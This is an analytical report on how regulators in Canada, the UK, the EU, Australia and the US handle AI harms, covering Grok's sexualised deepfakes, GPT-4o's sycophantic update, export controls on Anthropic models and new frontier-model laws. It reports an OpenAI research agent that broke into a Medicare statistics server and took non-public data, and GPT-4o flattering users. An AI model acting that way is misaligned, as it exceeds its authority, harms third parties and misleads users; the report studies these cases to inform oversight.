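One victim, the British MP Jess Asato, sued xAI in July 2026 over sexualised images and a video that users had made of her with Grok after she criticised Musk and the company. According to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026), her claim relies on data protection law and the misuse of private information, and she is asking the court to make xAI introduce lasting technical safeguards. Her lawyers argue that Grok's standing instructions put no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, and that xAI chose this deliberately. If she wins, the judgment could bind xAI even if Parliament has not extended the Online Safety Act.

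### Who is responsible for an image that a user requested?

The Canadian commissioner is the only authority in the table known to have reached a finding on the companies' conduct. The commissioner had to decide whether X and xAI were responsible at all, since users had requested every image. The companies argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that those users had personal or artistic purposes, which Canadian privacy law exempts.

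The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument. The companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, and their privacy policies stated that they collected people's prompts and photographs. They therefore needed express consent from the people in the images, and they had no process for obtaining it. The commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a service of this kind, but concluded that the companies then needed safeguards strong enough to prevent the images. Under this reasoning, other image tools that cannot check consent would also have to be designed to prevent such images. British and Irish authorities apply different laws and may reach different conclusions, though they will probably hear the same argument about users.

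The finding also describes how the companies missed the risk. X had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model, but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it regarded the account as just another way to access existing features. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok published its pictures to everyone who could read the thread. xAI's assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail, but rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

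X made a similar omission under EU law. None of its three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it, and wants the Commission to stop platforms from omitting built-in products. This is a serious weakness in any law that relies on companies to assess their own risks, because a company can produce a thorough report that omits its most dangerous feature.

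The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to yearly independent audits, regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes and quarterly reports with statistics. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* quotes the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as saying of the suspension, "I can't force them to do it." Canada has made the clearest finding, though its remedies are among the weakest. Ofcom and the European Commission can impose strong remedies but have not made a finding.

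### Ofcom's October update

On 14 October Ofcom reported its progress in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that, in certain circumstances, accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could open pornographic posts behind X's age gate. The fault was not directly related to how people had used Grok, and X corrected it after Ofcom raised it.

Ofcom then stopped assessing whether X had properly considered the risks to children, protected them from harmful content and handled complaints about such content. It made no finding on these duties and may return to them. It is still investigating how X assessed the risks of illegal content and tried to prevent and remove such content, along with X's related duties on reporting and complaints.

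The October update does not report what Grok could still produce. Ofcom's researchers examined X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts that Ofcom managed, as it announced at the time. Digital Policy Alert describes the exercise as a "behavioural audit". Ofcom does not appear to have published the results. Some news coverage of the update mentioned sexualised images that Grok was still making, but the evidence came from Reuters tests that were by then more than eight months old.

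Ofcom still has to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law. If it finds that there are, it would then issue a provisional decision. It planned to publish another update before the end of the year.

The risk assessment part of the case may be easier to prove than the rest. The Act requires a service to update its risk assessment before making a significant change, and Ofcom asked about this when it opened the investigation. X has had to assess the risk of illegal content since March 2025, and the "Edit Image" button launched nine months later. If Ofcom decides that the button was a significant change, it can check whether X had an updated assessment on the day of the launch. Whether X's filters were good enough is, by contrast, a matter of judgment, and the company can argue that determined users will defeat any filter.

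### How the authorities divided the work

EU law had already settled part of how regulators would divide the work. When the European Commission opens a case under the Digital Services Act, national regulators lose their power to act on the same suspected breaches, as RPC explains. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads for X. But each rule applies only within its own law, so X's Irish company faces the European Commission and the DPC at the same time. Both are asking, in different legal terms, whether X considered the danger before it let people use Grok on the platform. The DPC already had an inquiry into the use of X posts to train Grok, so there are three EU cases about the same chatbot.

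Despite this overlap, the EU cases may leave out images that never appeared on X. The Data Protection Commission describes its inquiry as concerning Grok functions "within the X platform" and names only X's company. The European Commission's case is also about X, but it could still cover standalone Grok if the Commission accepts Vergnolle's view that the different versions are related systems. xAI would have good reason to contest that view.

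In Britain, Ofcom and the ICO coordinated voluntarily. They announced their next steps on the same day, and both belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the CMA and the FCA. The forum lets them share expertise and align their approaches, but it has no powers of its own. They divided the work sensibly, with Ofcom examining how the images spread and the ICO examining how the companies used the photographs and designed Grok. The ICO's case also covers the part of xAI's conduct that Ofcom could not investigate.

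Both authorities still need much of the same evidence, such as what safeguards were in place in December and when X learned that they were failing. Answering twice is extra work for the companies, though not very much for businesses of their size. Overlap also gives some protection against legal mistakes. When the Rome court annulled the Italian fine on OpenAI, no other European authority had issued a decision on the same conduct. If X persuades a court that @Grok's posts are not user-generated content, the ICO's case will continue.

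Coordination helped the regulators start quickly. Macfarlanes admired the British authorities for launching coordinated investigations within four weeks, but ten months later neither authority had announced a finding.

### An unusually visible harm

Because @Grok posted these images in public, journalists and researchers could sample thousands of them, estimate a total and watch the number fall after X changed the tool. No outsider could do the same for standalone Grok, and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it couldn't either. If the images had stayed in private conversations, regulators might have learned of them only from victims who happened to find them.

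The harm was also easy to recognise, since anyone can see what is wrong with a picture of an undressed child, and sharing one is a crime in most countries. Someone who receives dangerous advice about medicines, however, may never realise it, and a user whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may think the conversation went well. The speed of the first responses to the Grok images is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a regulator would notice these less visible harms.

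The lack of results is more informative. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect on disinformation or addictive design if the Commission cannot act effectively against child sexual abuse material, the most clearly illegal content. The challenge is fair, but ten months is not long for a Digital Services Act case. The Commission took two years to impose its earlier fine on X for different violations. It is also under pressure from the US administration to scale back enforcement.

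xAI is not a typical provider either. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites from press reports, for most of 2025 the Grok team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members. The incident is strong evidence that this company took too few precautions. It is much weaker evidence about providers that tested their image tools more carefully, or about how readily those providers would cooperate with a regulator.

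### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

Without waiting for the Commission's case, EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

With a specific ban, the authority avoids much of the work that has slowed the cases against X. It does not have to show that a platform misjudged a systemic risk, and it can act against an app far too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest rules. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom could fine the owner of the nudification site Undress.cc only over age checks.

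General-purpose image tools are harder to regulate. An app that advertises "undress anyone" is plainly a nudification app, but most people may use a tool like Grok Imagine to improve holiday photographs or draw cartoons. An authority that acts against such a tool will probably ask whether the provider did enough to prevent the forbidden images. Ofcom, the Commission and the ICO have been examining a similar question since the start of the year, and regulators would still need evidence to answer it under a new law.

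Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones, and argues that the people behind Grok removed its safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. This objection is persuasive for images on X, because the Digital Services Act already required the company to deal with the risk, but less so for small apps and standalone services, which had fewer duties. The ban does not stop companies from launching features before assessing them properly, and it took effect almost a year after the images appeared. Legislators could write the ban because they could describe the forbidden result in a sentence, but they would find it much harder to describe in advance the replies that make a depressed person worse.

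## Can sector rules reach risks that appear in every field?

Australia changed its answer to this question within a year. In December 2025, its National AI Plan left AI to existing laws and regulators. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, the prime minister announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The breach was a cross-cutting risk, meaning one that comes from the model itself and so can appear in every field where people use it.

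### The case for regulation by field

Supporters of regulation by sector point out that harm depends on context. An invented quotation does little damage in a short story but could be serious in a court filing or a patient's notes. A general AI regulator would have to either set one tolerable error rate for all these uses or duplicate existing regulators by hiring specialists in medicine, credit and every other field. UK ministers have argued similarly since 2023. In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the national plan that deals with harm, also concludes that existing regulators are best placed to judge AI in their own sectors.

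Specialist knowledge helps sector regulators notice problems that an AI engineer could miss. The FDA's advisers, for example, doubted that a waiting list would be a suitable comparison group in trials of a therapy chatbot.

Existing law also binds companies now, before any new Act is passed. The Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who use AI products have the same protections as buyers of ordinary goods and services, and it proposed only a few clarifications. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, broad principles rarely need amending when technology changes, but businesses can't be sure how the principles apply until courts have decided some cases. Courts have decided very few cases about chatbots, because many of the largest have settled or are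 still open.

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wanted to pause work on new rules for high-risk AI until officials had checked which risks existing regulators could not handle. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article from a defence think tank's website, accepts much of this reasoning. It says most AI risks are under control and names the right authorities for AI in medical devices and aviation. But it objects that no one is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

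### Five objections and the replies to them

The article in The Strategist draws on a survey by Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for an Australian AI Act. The charity asked 64 experts in AI, law, public policy and security about five threats, including misuse of open-weight models and agents that exceed their authority (Good Ancestors, *Horizon 2*, 2025). The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause more than nine deaths or A$20 million of damage in Australia within five years, and judged whether the government's measures were adequate.

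Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, rated the measures inadequate. The figure was 80% for agents that exceed their authority, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The survey is weak evidence of how large the dangers are, because experts who answer a campaigning charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and they are forecasting events that have rarely or never happened.

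The Strategist calls for rules for developers because developers are the "chokepoint" for many of these threats, while sector regulators often deal only with the companies that use a model. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a related complaint about developers who pass liability on to deployers. Defenders of sector rules can reply that a bank's regulator reaches the provider through the bank's contracts, and that data protection and consumer law bind providers directly. That is a good answer for a bank's chatbot but a weaker one for someone who asks ChatGPT about a pension, because no regulated firm stands between that person and the provider.

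Critics also say that regulators act too late. The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused financial regulators of waiting to see what happened, and most of the enforcement cases against chatbot companies began after people had complained or come to harm. Device regulators are an exception because they review many products before sale, but only those with a medical purpose. Ireland's data protection authority has also persuaded companies to change products before launch, though a company can decline its recommendations until it opens a case.

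Critics also object that each authority can investigate only part of the problem. For example, Ofcom could not investigate how standalone Grok made illegal images. The ICO could, because the images showed recognisable people and so data protection law applied. This supports the view that overlapping regulators fill gaps in one another's powers. But data protection law may not fill the gap when a model explains how to attack a power station, because the model need not use anyone's personal data except the attacker's.

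Good Ancestors has warned that one developer's model could end up in energy, water, communications and transport systems, so compromising that model would endanger them all. Seers reported for Reuters that the Mills Review identified a similar danger in finance, where firms that share a model could fail in the same way at the same time.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. These faults could equally affect conversations about medication, divorce or loans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The episode partly supports defenders of the current system, because a correction to the model also reaches every field at once, and no regulator had to order this one. But the public depended on OpenAI to notice the faults and act on them. In an account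 published that May, OpenAI said that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because the measured results looked good.

Some risks have no obvious sector. Laws on dangerous pathogens control materials and require laboratories to be licensed, but none of the usual regulators is responsible for deciding what a chatbot may explain about a virus. The Australian plan assigned the worst risks to the Department of Home Affairs, the intelligence agencies and the police. These bodies can pursue a person who plans an attack, but that power doesn't give them authority over a model's design.

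### Six risks tested

The table below applies both arguments to six risks. It covers laws that existing authorities enforce in Australia, the EU, the UK and the US, but not laws written specifically for AI models. Seeing "inside the model" means obtaining the provider's test results, training records or the model's parameters, not just talking to the finished chatbot.

| Risk | Who can bind the provider? | Before release? | Can they see inside the model? | What they have done |
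|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Data protection authorities, if the answer is about a real person; consumer authorities, if customers were misled; device regulators, if the product has a medical purpose | Only device regulators | They can demand documents and test results | Italy made DeepSeek's promise of clearer warnings binding; nobody appears to have set an acceptable error rate for a general chatbot |
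| Emotional dependence | Consumer authorities; the European Commission, for ChatGPT | No, though OpenAI must assess some major changes in advance in the EU | The FTC demanded internal data from seven companies in 2025 | US states have sued over related harms; no final ruling |
| Mass persuasion | The European Commission, for ChatGPT's effect on elections | As for emotional dependence | The Commission can demand data and explanations | Warnings, but apparently no order against a chatbot provider |
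| Help with cyberattacks | The US Commerce Department, through export controls | Yes, in some cases | Government testers can, if the provider agrees | Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 over security fears |
| Help with biological weapons | Possibly the US Commerce Department | Possibly | Government testers can, if the provider agrees | No public order on this ground |
| Agents acting against instructions | Police, if there was a crime; data protection authorities, if personal data were involved | No | Investigators can demand records once they have a case | No penalty for the Medicare breach; the FTC is investigating safety incidents |

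False answers and emotional dependence support the case for sector rules fairly well, because several authorities can act on these risks and what counts as harm differs between a pharmacy and a companion app. The weaknesses are timing and the difficulty of proving that a design caused a person's dependence.

Mass persuasion doesn't clearly belong to any one regulator's field. Election law usually binds parties and campaigners, not chatbot providers. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first, regardless of the simulated voter's views. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers to prevent such use, but it did not order them to. The chatbots' answers may have been an error rather than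 an attempt to influence anyone, but outsiders can't easily tell which without the providers' records.

The table shows only one strong power over providers for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it belongs to one country's national security programme. For agents, the existing powers depend on whether someone committed a crime or the agent took personal data.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

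To illustrate the danger of unauthorised behaviour, Good Ancestors described an agent that breaks into confidential databases when asked to do market research. Less than ten months later, something very similar happened in Australia after OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages.

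The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the site's internal files, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

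OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

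The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information it took has since become public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

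Existing law barely applied to OpenAI. ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that the company will face no criminal penalties. Computer crime laws generally apply only to a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and nobody is known to have asked the agent to break in. Duties to report a data breach usually fall on the organisation that holds the data, which in this case was Services Australia, and it didn't know about the breach. OpenAI did know, but had no clear duty to report it.

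A defender of existing law could accept all this and still doubt that Australia needs a new regulator. The government could amend the criminal law and the reporting rules, and leave enforcement to the police and the cyber agencies. The government's own review partly supports this approach. One of its 18 recommendations is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model which behaves harmfully and don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Such an offence would remove the need to find a person who intended the break-in.

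Better security would also have helped, whether the intruder was an agent or a person. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) had reported two years earlier that national auditors found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective".

The Australian government intends to go further, with a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching mandatory safety and security duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 and have not yet set the penalties. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that fines can be large enough to worry companies this wealthy, and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable.

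An Australian parliamentary committee asked for independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not bind a company that trains its models elsewhere. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

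Without a rule, OpenAI had no deadline to meet and no designated official to tell, so its warning went to an inbox that nobody checked that day. The government also had no fixed penalty to impose, and is now designing one in response to a single embarrassing incident.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

In the same month, the US government used a much older law to far greater effect. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026).

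The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of the larger Mythos 5 release. Everyone lost access to the models, probably because a public chatbot can't easily tell which of its users are American.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Within weeks, though, OpenAI also restricted its GPT-5.6 models, initially offering them only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and objected to making the arrangement a long-term default.

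Two think tanks that often disagree about regulation described the result similarly. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration had reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

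The episode is the best evidence that an existing power can apply to a model itself. Italy's data protection authority could block ChatGPT only in Italy, whereas the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's models from use altogether, and didn't have to wait until someone had used them to cause serious harm. This weakens the claim that old laws can't deal with general-purpose models, at least for the country where the developer is based. Australia and Britain have no comparable power over Anthropic. Export law also doesn't cover some risks in the table, such as companion chatbots that make Americans dependent on them.

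This approach made regulation less predictable. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of case-by-case interventions, without clear rules, that left companies very uncertain. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), on the legal site Just Security, places the executive order in a longer pattern and argues that the administration prefers broad discretion to ordinary rulemaking. A hospital that had built a service on Fable would have lost the model for 19 days, and could not have looked up beforehand what might trigger a ban or how to end one. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, points to good evidence that predictable regulation matters for innovation.

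Discretion also makes motives hard to judge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting over military uses of Claude. The restrictions on OpenAI's models two weeks later count against that explanation, though they don't rule it out. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the government had treated the two companies alike. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the disagreement is largely about procedure.

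### Regulators' staff, skills and legal gaps

In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Regulating AI in the UK*, which compared the law with the government's new plan to rely on existing regulators. The institute found that large parts of the economy, such as recruitment, education and policing, had no regulator or only a patchwork of them. Lawyers working for the institute also found that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people from harm by AI or give them a workable route to redress. The institute wanted more money for regulators and new legal duties.

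That map is now partly out of date. The Online Safety Act became law three months later, and the CMA has since gained the power to fine companies for breaking consumer law. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 went against the institute's advice by loosening the restrictions on decisions that software makes without human involvement.

Lack of money has been a persistent complaint. In February 2024 the UK government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools for AI. That May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". Split equally among the 13 or more regulators with a role in AI, it would give each at most about £770,000, enough to pay a few specialists for a year or two. The largest regulators can hire their own experts, so the shortage probably affects small ones most, even though they must deal with the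 same few models.

Auditors have found legal gaps as well as missing skills. In a May 2025 report on AI in finance, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said that the regulator of credit unions, unlike the main banking regulators, has no authority to examine the technology companies that serve the firms it supervises. If a credit union and a bank used the same model from the same supplier, only the bank's regulator could inspect the supplier's service. The auditors had pointed out this gap before, and again asked Congress to close it.

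Regulators reviewing their own sector sometimes assume that someone else will deal with whatever falls outside their remit. In *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), the TGA reviewed Australian health law and expected much of the legislation to need only minor and technical changes. For the remaining gaps, it suggested economy-wide safeguards, such as the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government was then considering. The national plan published that December relied on existing law instead of introducing those rules.

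A technical institute can supply some of the expertise that regulators lack. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources designed Australia's AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators, which would keep their legal powers. This is sensible because 13 regulators don't each need a laboratory. But an institute that depends on companies' consent may not see the model that causes the trouble. The Medicare agent, for example, was an internal one that OpenAI had not released. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The new law will depend on finding them, whichever body employs them.

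### Coordination bodies and duties on the model itself

Governments can try to fill these gaps by linking existing regulators more closely, or by placing duties on a model's developer that apply in every field where the model is used. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which links existing regulators, could help them compare what each has learned about false answers from the same model. But the forum has no powers of its own, so it doesn't change the table's entries for biological weapons or disobedient agents.

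Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as it did for the largest chatbots. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

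The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which requires them always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. These closely match the last four risks in the table, for which sector regulators have the fewest powers.

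California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

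New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has put the office that will oversee the law inside its financial regulator, which has experience supervising large companies.

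| Approach | Gaps in the six-risk table that it fills | Gaps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination bodies | Authorities can combine their evidence on false answers and emotional dependence | No new power over a provider |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can bind the provider and examine the model on persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | No approval before release; false answers and dependence are not among the four named risks |
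| SB 53 | Published plans and incident reports on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | No power to inspect or stop a model; little on persuasion, dependence or ordinary false answers |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting | Similar to SB 53 |

Both state laws seem at first to solve the problem Australia had. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. A 72-hour deadline from that date would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

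However, the breach, in which an agent read some files on a statistics website, would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident. California's definition requires death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York's amended law largely follows it. Even if the breach had counted, the report would have gone to officials in California or New York, not to the government whose website the agent had entered. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, so whether they cover an internal agent would also be open to dispute.

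Australia's review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents, and explore legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. Authorities in every field could then learn of a near miss reported in one, which none of the older laws achieves. Australia would still rely on companies overseas to detect incidents and report them honestly, and OpenAI took almost two months to find this incident in its own records.
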